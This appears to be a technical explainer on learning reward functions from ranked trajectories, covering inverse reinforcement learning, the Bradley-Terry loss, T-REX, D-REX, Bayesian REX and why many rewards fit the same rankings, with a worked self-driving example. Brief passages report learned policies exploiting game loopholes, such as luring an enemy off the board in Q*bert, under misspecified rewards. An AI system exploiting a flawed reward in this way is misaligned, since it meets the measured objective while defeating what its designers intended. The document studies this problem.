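# Inferring Reward Functions from Ranked Trajectories and Testing Them Against Intent

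## What is being inferred, and from what?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from behaviour. The input is a record of what a person or program did, or of how a person judged that behaviour. The output is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number. A second program can then learn to bring about situations with high numbers. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer writes the reward function first and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Arora and Doshi (2018), in their survey, describe IRL as a way to model another agent's preferences without specifying its reward function by hand. Economists who study workers' job choices or physicians' treatment decisions face much the same task, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that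 one of their standard models is mathematically the same as one common form of IRL.

Hand-written reward functions go wrong often enough to justify inferring the reward from ranked trajectories instead. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and compared the total rewards for two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking place. They could estimate both totals for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total, which presumably none of the designers wanted. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked satisfactory.

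Learning from rankings relies on an observation in the same paper that people find it hard to score whole trips consistently but sometimes find it easy to say which of two trips was better. Almost everyone would readily rank the crash below the parked car, even though hardly anyone could put a number on it.

### The model behind the terms

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that makes one choice after another. In the form that Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) use in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, it has five parts:

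- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself (for a car: its position, its speed, whatever is on the road ahead);
- a set of actions, such as braking or driving on;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, and the route by which the agent got there makes no difference;
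- a reward function R, which gives each state s a number R(s);
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. Running a policy once produces a trajectory: the sequence of states, sometimes with the actions, that the agent passes through. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards,

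R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

For tasks that end, such as a single trip, the sum of rewards without γ is often enough. Because transitions involve chance, one policy can produce different trajectories, so the measure of a policy is its expected return. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected return.

A separate number for every possible state of a road would be unmanageable. Researchers therefore often describe a state by features, which are measured properties such as speed or the distance to the car in front, and write the reward as a weighted sum of them:

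R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Here φ₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s, and the weight w₁ determines how much that feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. A trajectory's feature counts are the sums of each feature along it, or discounted sums if rewards are discounted. Its return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its weight. Two trajectories with the same feature counts therefore have the same return, whatever the weights. The form is less restrictive than it looks because, as Brown, Goo and Niekum point out, the features can themselves be the outputs of a neural network. Once the features are fixed, inferring the reward function means inferring the weights.

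### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the inverse problem its first formal treatment, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from an expert who behaves optimally and look for a reward function under which the expert's policy is the best one available. For a finite set of states this is a set of linear inequalities. Rename the actions so that the expert's choice in every state has the label a₁. Then, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

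(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is now the list of rewards for all states, I is the identity matrix, and P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the discounted reward the expert can expect from each state onwards. The first bracket compares where the expert's action leads with where action a leads. So the condition requires that replacing the expert's action with another, in any state, never raises the expected return.

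Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding preferences of their own. Among the rewards that fit, they favoured small ones that separate the expert's action as widely as possible from the next best. These are sensible rules for breaking ties, but the expert's behaviour provides no evidence for them.

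Researchers infer a reward instead of just copying the expert's actions because a reward can guide an agent in states the expert never visited. Ng and Russell considered the reward function a more compact and transferable description of a task than the policy.

This procedure depends on an assumption about how behaviour relates to goals. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists the three usual ones: the demonstrator acts optimally, chooses better actions with higher probability (Boltzmann rationality), or acts as randomly as is compatible with doing well (causal entropy maximisation). All three treat the demonstrator as optimal apart from some noise. If a driver brakes late because of slow reflexes, an algorithm with this assumption must find a reward under which late braking is nearly optimal. A machine that optimises that reward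 will also brake late, even though it doesn't have slow reflexes.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call it a critical flaw of existing methods that a poor demonstrator leads to a poor learner. The guarantee that Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has this limitation. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs about as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. This is enough when the demonstrator is an excellent pilot, but of little use when the demonstrator is a beginner.

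Even a perfect expert's demonstrations don't show how the actions the expert never takes compare with each other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) illustrates this with a very small example. From a single starting state, an agent can take action a, b or c, and the expert always takes a. An IRL algorithm may return a reward of 1 for the state that a leads to and 0 for the other two, because this reward makes the expert optimal. But b may be far worse than c, and if a becomes unavailable, the learner has no reason to prefer c to b.

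### What rankings change

A ranking can supply the comparison that the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal. Someone ranks a set of trajectories, none of which has to be good, without needing to score them. The learner then looks for a reward function that gives the higher-ranked trajectory of each pair the higher return, usually by minimising a loss that grows when the predicted order is wrong. In the three-action case, a ranking of a above c above b excludes the reward function that gives b and c the same reward; Brown, Goo and Niekum extended Castro's result in this way. A single strict preference also excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere.

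Learning from rankings also changes what is assumed about people. The demonstrator no longer has to act nearly optimally, but whoever ranks the demonstrations has to judge them correctly. A beginner's ten bad drives, sorted from worst to least bad, contain evidence about what makes a drive better, and the learner can use that evidence to outperform the best of the ten. Brown and colleagues describe this as a change from finding a reward that justifies the demonstrations to finding one that explains their ranking.

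The method, called T-REX, was tested on eight Atari games, with twelve ranked runs per game from partly trained programs. The policy trained on the learned reward beat the best run in seven games. In the racing game Enduro, it scored 586.8 against a best run of 84, but in the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0 against a best run of 13,235. These rankings came from the games' true scores, which a user with no reward function would not have. With rankings from paid online workers, who ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, the method still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

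A comparison on small grid worlds isolates the effect of the ranking more cleanly. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) gives the same imperfect demonstrations to an ordinary Bayesian IRL method and to B-REX, a Bayesian method that uses their ranking. It measures policy loss, which is how much less return the resulting policy earns than the best possible one. With two demonstrations, the loss was 3.512 for the ordinary method and 1.796 for B-REX. With thirty, the losses were 3.158 and 0.006, so the extra data did very little for the method that ignored the ranking. The ordinary method assumes that every demonstration is good, which puts it at a disadvantage when most are bad. But a variant that received the top and bottom of twenty ranked demonstrations, labeled "good" and "bad", still had a loss of 0.843 at its best setting, compared with 0.006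 for B-REX.

The ranking need not come from a person who watches trajectories. Castro and colleagues had satellite-positioning records of 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou and ranked drivers higher the smaller the share of the day they spent without a passenger. Brown, Goo and Niekum train a program to copy the demonstrations, add more and more random noise to its actions, and rank the noisier runs lower. Both methods take little human effort, but they replace a person's judgement with a proxy. For example, passengers may still prefer to avoid a taxi driver who spends little time without one.

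### What "intent" means

The goal is to infer the intended reward, which is the reward function that expresses what the person wants. The person can use it to judge that one trip was better than another, but usually cannot write it down. Castro and colleagues give the example of riding a bicycle. A penalty for falling over is easy to specify, but good riding involves many other things, which teachers describe or demonstrate instead of listing them with weights. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states more generally that the objective of most real-world tasks is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, formalize this idea by defining a reward function as human-aligned if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. They add that designing such functions is still largely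 left to experts, who still make common mistakes.

The idea of a single intended reward is an idealisation. It assumes that a person's wishes about driving can be expressed as one number per state and that the person applies them consistently. It also assumes that it is clear whose wishes count. Knox and colleagues name passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives, with priorities that may differ by region. The idealisation is still useful because it gives "the wrong reward" a definite meaning.

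### A car, a pedestrian and a dog

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes how a reward can fit the rankings and still be wrong. A self-driving car learns from ranked trips in which the driver always stops when someone crosses the road with dogs. Dogs are seldom out alone, so a dog without a person may never appear in the data. The intended reward favours stopping for pedestrians or dogs, but the car may learn to stop only when both are present, and then it may not stop for a loose dog. Mahmud and colleagues use this case to introduce REVEALE, a method that checks a learned reward by having the agent explain it.

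A simplified version with two features and invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Feature P counts the car's failures to stop for a pedestrian, and feature D counts its failures to stop for a dog. The intended weights on (P, D) are (−2, −1), so the intended return of a trip, without discounting, is −2P − D. A real person would surely want a wider gap between the weights, but small numbers are easier to handle.

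| Trip | P | D | Intended return | In the ranked data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for a pedestrian with a dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, ranked higher |
| Fails to stop for a pedestrian with a dog | 1 | 1 | −3 | Yes, ranked lower |
| Fails to stop for a pedestrian alone | 1 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Fails to stop for a dog alone | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |

In this version, every recorded encounter involves both a pedestrian and a dog, so every ranked pair places a trajectory with counts (0, 0) above one with counts (1, 1). The person who did the ranking could easily place trips with counts (1, 0) and (0, 1), but is never asked to because the data contain no such trips. The weights (−3, 0) give both recorded trips the same returns as the intended weights, but they put no penalty on driving at a dog.

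Which reward function does a learning algorithm return from data like this, and how could anyone tell that it is the wrong one before the car encounters a dog on its own?

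## How is a reward function fitted to ranked trajectories?

A ranking records which of two trajectories was better but not by how much, and people sometimes rank a pair the wrong way round. Fitting a reward function to such data requires a formula that gives the probability of each ranking under any candidate reward function. A program can then search for the candidate that makes the recorded rankings most probable. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time.

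### The Bradley-Terry model

In this model every item has a strength, which is a positive number, and the probability that an item wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. To apply the model to trajectories, researchers set the strength of a trajectory τ to exp(βR(τ)), where R(τ) is its return under the candidate reward and β is a number that is at least 0. The exponential keeps the strength positive even when the return is negative. The probability that someone ranks trajectory B above trajectory A is then

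P(B above A) = exp(βR(B)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βR(B)) gives

P(B above A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(B) − R(A)]))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where the two returns are equal. Its value depends only on the difference between the returns, so adding ten points to both trips doesn't change it.

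The parameter β sets how reliable we assume the rankings are. At β = 0 the rankings are random, and when β is large the trajectory with the higher return is almost always ranked higher. In between, people make more mistakes when the returns are close, which seems realistic. But the model doesn't account for other sources of error. For example, someone who overlooks a small dog in the video may misjudge a pair whose returns are far apart.

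Treating the judgements as independent, the program multiplies the probabilities of all recorded rankings to get the likelihood of the data. In practice it takes the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

Loss = −Σ log P(B above A), summed over all pairs in which B has the higher rank

A pair of trajectories adds almost nothing to the loss if the candidate reward gives the recorded order a probability near 1, and it adds more as that probability falls towards 0. This is the standard cross-entropy loss for training classifiers, and here the classifier predicts which of the two trajectories has the higher rank.

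The two recorded trips in the driving example have feature counts (0, 0) and (1, 1), so their returns differ by 3 under the intended weights (−2, −1). With β = 1, the probability of the recorded ranking is 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. The loss is −ln 0.953 = 0.049. A reward of zero everywhere gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. Weights of (1, 0), which reward the car for driving at pedestrians, give a probability of 0.269 and a loss of 1.313.

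The weights (−3, 0), under which dogs don't affect the reward, also produce a difference of 3 and therefore the same loss of 0.049. The starting point of the search determines which of these rewards a program returns. Gradient descent, the usual search method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In every recorded pair, the two trajectories differ by the same amount in P as in D, so each step changes both weights equally. A search that starts at (0, 0) passes through (−1.5, −1.5), while one that starts at (−2, 1) passes through (−3, 0).

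When a candidate already puts every pair in the right order, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the search never reaches a minimum. For example, doubling the intended weights to (−4, −2) cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.002 without changing how the policies rank against each other. To avoid this problem, engineers stop the search after a fixed number of steps or fix the overall size of the weights.

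Contradictory rankings remove the problem, because large weights then increase the loss. If people rank the same kind of pair one way nine times out of ten, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.9 for that ranking, which corresponds to a difference in return of ln 9, or about 2.2. The minority of wrong answers shrinks the difference but doesn't reverse it. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) also allows ties by entering a pair of equally good trajectories in the data in both orders, so that the loss for that pair is lowest when the two returns are equal.

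### T-REX, step by step

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) applies this loss to a neural network that takes the screen of a video game as input. Brown and colleagues used twelve runs per Atari game, which give 66 ranked pairs. That is very little data for a network, so T-REX first creates more pairs from the same runs. It picks two runs, cuts a snippet of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labels the snippet from the better run as better. Repeating this produced 6,000 training pairs for most of the games.

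Some of these labels are wrong, because a good run can contain bad stretches. Brown and colleagues reduced one source of error by starting the better run's snippet no earlier than the worse run's. Otherwise the program would sometimes compare the opening of a good game with a later stage of a poor one. They note that the rule also encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained using snippets scored no points, so the researchers used 2,000 pairs of thinned-out full runs instead.

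The second step is to fit the network, which takes four consecutive frames and returns one number, the reward for that moment. The program adds up these numbers over each snippet, puts the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the network to lower the loss. Brown and colleagues covered the on-screen score and number of remaining lives, because the network could otherwise rely on the score without learning anything about the game.

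In the last step, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the game for 50 million frames to maximize the learned reward. This stage uses no new rankings, whereas an earlier method by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), which also combined demonstrations with comparisons, used 3,400 labels collected during policy training.

The table shows the trained policies' scores under the real rules of each game. For the "true rankings" column, the researchers ranked the runs by game score. For the last two columns, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, ranked the same runs.

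| Game | Best run shown | T-REX, true rankings | Worker pairs in the right order | T-REX, worker rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
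| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

The scores are somewhat inflated because Brown and colleagues trained three policies per game and reported only the best. The scores also don't show that the learned reward was right in the seven games where T-REX, given true rankings, beat the best run. The researchers checked this separately by comparing the network's predicted returns with the true scores, including for runs much better than any it had trained on. The two agreed well in five games and poorly in Pong, Q*bert and Hero.

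In Pong, the network assigned higher reward to long games, in which neither side wins clearly, probably because every demonstration was a loss and a player who loses slowly is usually better than one who loses quickly. In Q*bert, the learned reward was a poor guide to the score, but the policy happened to find a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. A policy can therefore score highly even when the learned reward function misrepresents the game's objective.

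Hero is a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and fights enemies. Brown and colleagues attribute the score of 0 to the game's complexity. When they used runs by human beginners, T-REX beat the best human run in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball but did worse in two other maze games, scoring 0 against the human's 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge and 551 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman.

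A later result by Brown and colleagues helps explain when a learner can beat its demonstrations. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, success is guaranteed if

J* − J_D > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

J* is the best possible expected return and J_D is the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. The term d measures how far the trained policy's feature counts are from those of an optimal policy, and e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. Poor demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because they leave more room for improvement, but small reward errors can make it hard to meet. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in a single state adds 2 to the right-hand side, even if that state never appears in the data. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so T-REX can succeed without meeting it, as it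 evidently did in Q*bert.

### How many wrong rankings can it take?

Brown and colleagues first tested the effect of ranking errors with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task is to move forward as fast as possible. They sorted the runs by true return, then swapped neighbours at random until a chosen share of pairs was in the wrong order. Performance dropped little until about 15% of the pairs were wrong. This result comes from one simulated robot, and swapping neighbours mostly misorders runs of similar quality, where the Bradley-Terry model assumes errors are most likely.

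The Mechanical Turk workers made far more mistakes. Six workers judged each pair of videos, and the researchers used the most common answer, dropping pairs with a tie or a majority for "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues give an accuracy range of 63% to 88%, but this leaves out Enduro, where accuracy was 58.6%. The Enduro policy scored 587 with true rankings and practically nothing with the workers' rankings.

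Accuracy alone doesn't predict the outcome, however. Beam Rider had the second-lowest accuracy, 63%, but its policy did slightly better than with true rankings. In Pong, nearly 80% of the pairs were correct, but the policy did worse than the best run. The outcome presumably also depends on which pairs are wrong. Scattered errors partly cancel out, as in the nine-out-of-ten case above, but the network will learn any misconception the workers share about good play.

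### Rankings without a person

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), introduced in the previous section, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and ranks its noisier runs lower. At noise level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it learned by imitation. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used five noise levels from 0.02 to 1, recorded twenty runs at each, and passed the resulting ranking to T-REX.

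D-REX uses noise to identify which features matter. If a feature, such as collisions, becomes more common as the behaviour gets more random, the fitted reward will tend to penalise it. A feature that is equally common at all noise levels will have little effect on the reward. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong, where it scored −9.5 against the demonstration's 14. Its high score in Q*bert, 22,544 against 850, came from a known loophole in the game.

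D-REX assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. Brown and colleagues checked this on their nine tasks and found that performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that the assumption may not hold in more complex settings. The paper also raises a problem with both D-REX and T-REX, which fit a reward once and keep it fixed while the policy trains, even though the policy may reach states that the demonstrations never contained. Noise would not help much with this in the driving example, because it changes what the car does and not who crosses the road. If every dog in the simulator has an owner beside it, the noisy trips will never contain a dog alone.

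### From one reward to a distribution

T-REX returns a single reward function, the one with the lowest loss that its search found. Bayesian REX (B-REX) estimates how probable each candidate reward function is. It uses Bayes' rule, which says that a reward function's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability (before seeing the data) multiplied by the likelihood of the rankings under that function.

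No program can list every candidate reward function, so the standard approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the candidates that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Every step requires evaluating the likelihood, which is very slow for Bayesian methods that learn from unranked demonstrations. In their model, the probability that the demonstrator takes an action depends on the best return achievable by taking it. To calculate that return, the program has to solve a planning problem for each candidate, finding the best policy for that reward. In an Atari game, one such sample takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor, according to *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*.

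Computing the ranking likelihood requires no planning, because the trajectories already exist and the program only has to add up the candidate's rewards along each one and compare the totals. Running thousands of frames through a large network for every candidate would still be slow, and Bayesian REX avoids that too.

It first trains a network to summarise four frames of the game as 64 numbers. The training tasks include predicting which action links two successive states, predicting the next state, estimating how much time separates two states and reconstructing the image. The network also trains on the T-REX ranking loss. On its own, that loss might produce features that fit little beyond the rankings of twelve runs, so the paper adds the other tasks. The ranking loss is still important, because the final policy scored 0 in Enduro without it.

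The program then freezes the network except for its last layer. The reward is now a weighted sum of 64 fixed features, R(s) = w·φ(s), and the return of a trajectory is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the features along it. These sums don't depend on w, so the program calculates them once for each of the twelve runs and stores them. After that, finding all twelve returns for a new candidate takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. The random walk goes as follows:

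1. Choose random weights w and scale them to length 1.
2. Propose new weights by adding a little random noise to the current ones and scaling the result back to length 1.
3. Calculate likelihood times prior for both. If the proposal has the higher value, move to it. If it has the lower value, move to it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. Record the current weights and return to step 2.

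Fixing the length at 1 also keeps the weights from growing without limit. On an ordinary laptop, 100,000 steps take about five minutes. The tradeoff for this speed is that the walk can only change how much each of the 64 features counts. If an aspect of the game affects none of them, no choice of weights can include it in the reward. The paper lists detecting a missing feature as future work.

### The most probable reward and the rest of the posterior

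The driving example shows what a single answer leaves out. Suppose the data consist of one ranked pair, all weight vectors of length 1 are equally likely beforehand, and β = 1.

| Weights on (P, D) | Difference in return | Probability of the recorded ranking |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.71, −0.71): both matter equally | 1.41 | 0.804 |
| (−0.89, −0.45): the intended ratio | 1.34 | 0.793 |
| (−1, 0): dogs don't matter | 1.00 | 0.731 |
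| (−0.89, +0.45): driving at dogs is good | 0.45 | 0.610 |

The most probable reward puts equal weight on both features. The full posterior also shows that the reward that ignores dogs is 91% as probable, and that one that favours driving at dogs is 76% as probable. A program that returns only the most probable reward omits this information. More copies of the same pair would narrow the distribution around equal weights, even though none would contain a dog without a pedestrian. This would happen only because equal weights produce the largest difference in return among weight vectors of the same length.

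The choice of summary can also matter in practice. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* compares policies trained on the most probable reward with policies trained on the posterior mean, the average of all sampled weights. In Breakout the two scored almost the same, 393 and 391, both far above T-REX's 221. In Enduro the most probable reward scored 135 and the mean scored 488. (An appendix to the paper reverses these two scores, but a separate evaluation of the same policies, at 134 and 497, supports the main text.) The mean beat the best demonstration in all five games tested and beat T-REX in three of them. In Beam Rider, however, the most probable reward did slightly better than the mean, with 5,870 against 5,505.

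Averaging the samples still gives a single reward function, so it also doesn't show how much they disagree. The paper uses the samples' spread to estimate how badly a policy might do, including one that does nothing.

### How researchers fit rewards now

T-REX, D-REX and Bayesian REX date from 2019 and 2020, and the loss they use has changed little since. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most methods that learn from preferences still combine a Bradley-Terry-type model with the cross-entropy loss, adding only ways to reduce the number of labels needed or improve the policy. Language model developers use the same loss to learn from people's choices between two answers.

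The source of the comparisons has changed more. T-REX received a finished ranking, whereas many newer systems choose which pairs to have compared. *UBP2* (2026), for instance, assumes a limited number of comparisons and plans its exploration so that each one is informative. *MAPL* (2026) trains robots to walk, and its labels can come from either people or AI models. Its reward model is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it gives every state a score. The robot's reward at each step is the change in that score since the previous step.

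*Robometer* (2026) aims to build a reward model that works for many robots and tasks. The model compares whole videos, whereas an earlier method shows a vision-language model only the last frame of each trajectory. On recordings outside Robometer's training data, its average accuracy was 27.0% higher than the earlier method's when the two trajectories differed in quality and 32.4% higher when they showed different tasks. Using whole videos plausibly helps because two trajectories can end in the same position after very different behavior.

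Bayesian methods no longer depend on a frozen network. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let all the weights of a neural reward model vary, but only along 200 directions. They describe the posterior over these directions as a bell curve and update it after each answer with a Kalman filter, which engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The program draws sample reward functions from the curve and asks about the pair of trajectories whose comparison should best show which sample is right.

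Across twelve simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the new method was more than 40 times faster than Bayesian REX's approach, MCMC on the last layer, and predicted held-out preferences at least as well as the four alternatives. However, the answers in the main experiments came from a program that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so they contain only the kind of error the method assumes. None of the methods accurately predicted labels from a crowd of human annotators. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the annotators, which a bell curve with one peak cannot represent.

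Other recent work questions parts of the method other than the loss. A ranking applies to a whole trajectory or segment, but a policy usually learns from the reward at each step, and many different sets of per-step rewards add up to the same return. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this mismatch severely impairs learning which actions led to success. Their method updates the policy from whole segments and outperformed existing methods on simulated robot tasks.

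All these methods also assume that the recorded observations contain whatever the person was judging. An empty road looks the same on camera whether or not a dog ran behind a parked van a second earlier, so a reward function based only on the current image must assign both situations the same reward. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that estimates the hidden part of the situation from its observations so far. They derive an upper bound on the error of the fitted weights. One part of the bound shrinks as people supply more comparisons, but another comes from the learner's imperfect model of the hidden part, and further comparisons don't reduce it.

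## Why do many reward functions fit the same rankings?

Many reward functions put the same trajectories in the same order, even when the learner observes everything. Further comparisons don't remove this source of error, just as they don't remove the error from an imperfect view of the situation. For linear rewards, simple geometry shows which reward functions produce the same ranking.

### Each ranked pair keeps one side of a plane

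Let Φ_A and Φ_B be the feature counts of trajectories A and B, and suppose someone ranks B above A. Their returns are w·Φ_A and w·Φ_B, so a reward function puts this pair in the right order exactly when

w·(Φ_B − Φ_A) > 0

With two features, each choice of weights can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. The points where the left-hand side equals zero form a straight line through the origin, and the weights that fit the ranking are all the points on one side of it. With three features, the line becomes a plane. The region on one side is called a half-space, whatever the number of features. Each new pair adds another half-space, and only weights that lie in all of them fit all the rankings. Mahmud and colleagues call the set of reward functions with these weights the data-consistent reward set.

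All the boundaries pass through the origin, so the set of weight vectors that fit the rankings is a wedge or cone that extends without limit. To give it a finite size, Brown and colleagues include only weight vectors of length 1 or less. They call the volume of the remaining set the reward ambiguity.

The strict inequality excludes the all-zero reward, which passes the ≥ condition used for demonstrations. But the exclusion is narrow, because tiny weights such as (−0.001, −0.001) still pass. The Bradley-Terry model only makes the all-zero reward unlikely. Ten rankings have a probability of 1/1,024 under that reward, and any candidate that predicts them well soon becomes far more probable.

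Brown and colleagues also prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy does, because the ranking contains every comparison between the best policy and another one, plus the comparisons among the rest. But nobody has a complete ranking, and twelve ranked runs of a video game may well leave more ambiguity than demonstrations from a flawless expert.

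### What the driving data leave open

In the driving example, every ranked pair places a trip with counts (0, 0) above a trip with counts (1, 1). The difference is (−1, −1), so the condition on the weights is −w_P − w_D > 0, or

w_P + w_D < 0

Half of all possible weights satisfy this. The table shows four of them and the return each gives to a trip in which the car fails to stop.

| Weights (w_P, w_D) | Pedestrian with a dog | Pedestrian alone | Dog alone |
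|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1), as intended | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| (−3, 0) | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| (0, −3) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| (−4, 1) | −3 | −4 | +1 |

The reward function in the last row is the worrying one because it rewards the car for failing to stop for a lone dog. Yet all four functions give each recorded ranking the same probability, 0.953, and a hundred such rankings a probability of about 0.008. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between the functions therefore equal the prior odds, however many such rankings are recorded.

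If the person's rankings follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the share of correct rankings gradually shows that the two weights add up to −3, but it never shows how to divide the −3 between pedestrians and dogs. That division depends on something other than the data, such as the prior, the starting point of the search, or the rule that all weight vectors have length 1, which favoured equal weights in the previous section.

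Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, give the usual condition for avoiding this. A linear reward can be identified under the Bradley-Terry model only if the differences in feature counts span the whole feature space, meaning they point in as many independent directions as there are features. The driving data don't meet this condition, because there are two features but the differences all lie along one direction.

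One other kind of pair would be enough to determine both weights, at least if people judge it often. Suppose they also compare a clean trip with one in which the car fails to stop for a pedestrian without a dog. They would prefer the clean trip 88% of the time under the intended weights and 98% of the time under (−4, 1). Their error rate would therefore determine w_P, and w_D would follow from the sum. If people never made mistakes, though, both weight vectors would predict the same answer every time, and we would need a trip with a lone dog to tell them apart.

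Features that never appear are even less constrained. Mahmud and colleagues consider one candidate reward that makes the car stop for every object, including leaves and plastic bags. If no recorded trip contains a plastic bag, the plastic bag count is zero in every trip, so any weight on it fits the rankings.

Real features are more often correlated than inseparable. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlations among simulated drivers' values make it harder to learn how much each value matters. The drivers choose routes on a network inspired by Shanghai's roads. More data helps in such cases, but slowly. If one dog in a thousand walks alone, nearly all the recorded encounters give no information about the division between the two weights.

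If a data source never produces the exceptions, collecting more data from it won't add them. Mahmud and colleagues varied the number of trajectories from 2 to 2,048 and measured how well the learned rewards ranked trajectories in new environments. Accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories for linear rewards and at 1,024 for neural networks.

### What unlimited data leave open

Suppose that people compare every trajectory the car could produce, as many times as we like. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function these comparisons would still not reveal.

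The simplest reason is scale. Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the order of the trajectories and the best policy stay the same.

Adding a constant b to the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of trajectories of the same length, but it can change the ranking of trajectories of different lengths, because the total added depends on the number of steps. For example, suppose a 10-step trip has a return of 5 and a 20-step trip has a return of 0, without discounting. Adding 1 per step changes the returns to 15 and 20, so the longer trip becomes the better one. A constant can therefore change the best policy in any task where the agent influences when the episode ends. If trajectories are only compared with others of the same length, the rankings can't be used to determine the constant.

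The third change is potential shaping. Give every state s a number h(s), its potential, and let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as the present one. The new reward is

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

It works much like height on a hike. The agent collects a bonus for climbing to a state with a high potential and pays it back on the way down. Over a trajectory of n steps, the added terms are

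[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γh(sₙ) − h(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿh(sₙ) − h(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. A comparison between two trajectories is unchanged if this remainder is the same for both. That happens when they start from states with equal potential and either run forever, so that γⁿ goes to zero, or finish in an end state, where the potential is zero by definition.

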